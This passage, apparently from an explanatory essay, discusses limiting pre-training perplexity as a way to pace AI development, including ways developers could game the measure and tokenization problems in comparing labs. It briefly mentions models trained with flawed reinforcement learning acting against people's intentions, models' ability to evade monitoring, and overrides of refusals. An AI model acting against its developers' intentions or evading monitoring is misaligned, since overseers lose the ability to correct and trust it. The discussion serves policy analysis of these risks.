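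Kaplan's other objections concern incentives. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could, with almost no drawback, change its training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model as strong. Limiting only pre-training would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

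In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree that developers could game the measure. They suggest that a lab could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably do badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development.

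Even honest comparisons between companies are difficult, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the right word a probability of one quarter. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 on it, while a model that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of one half, has an average loss of 0.69 per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion if everyone used the same test text.

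The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Pachocki proposed using other measurements too and, according to Larsen and colleagues, acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training. Kaplan wants to track loss alongside the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

None of these proposals would detect an override of refusals. Pre-training loss is a property of the base model, so it does not change with what a customer later puts in the prompt. But it could help show how much ability a model gains from long contexts if developers reported it separately for tokens near the beginning and near the end of very long documents. A model that predicts the later tokens much better is learning a lot from what it has read, and evaluators would know to test it with full context windows.
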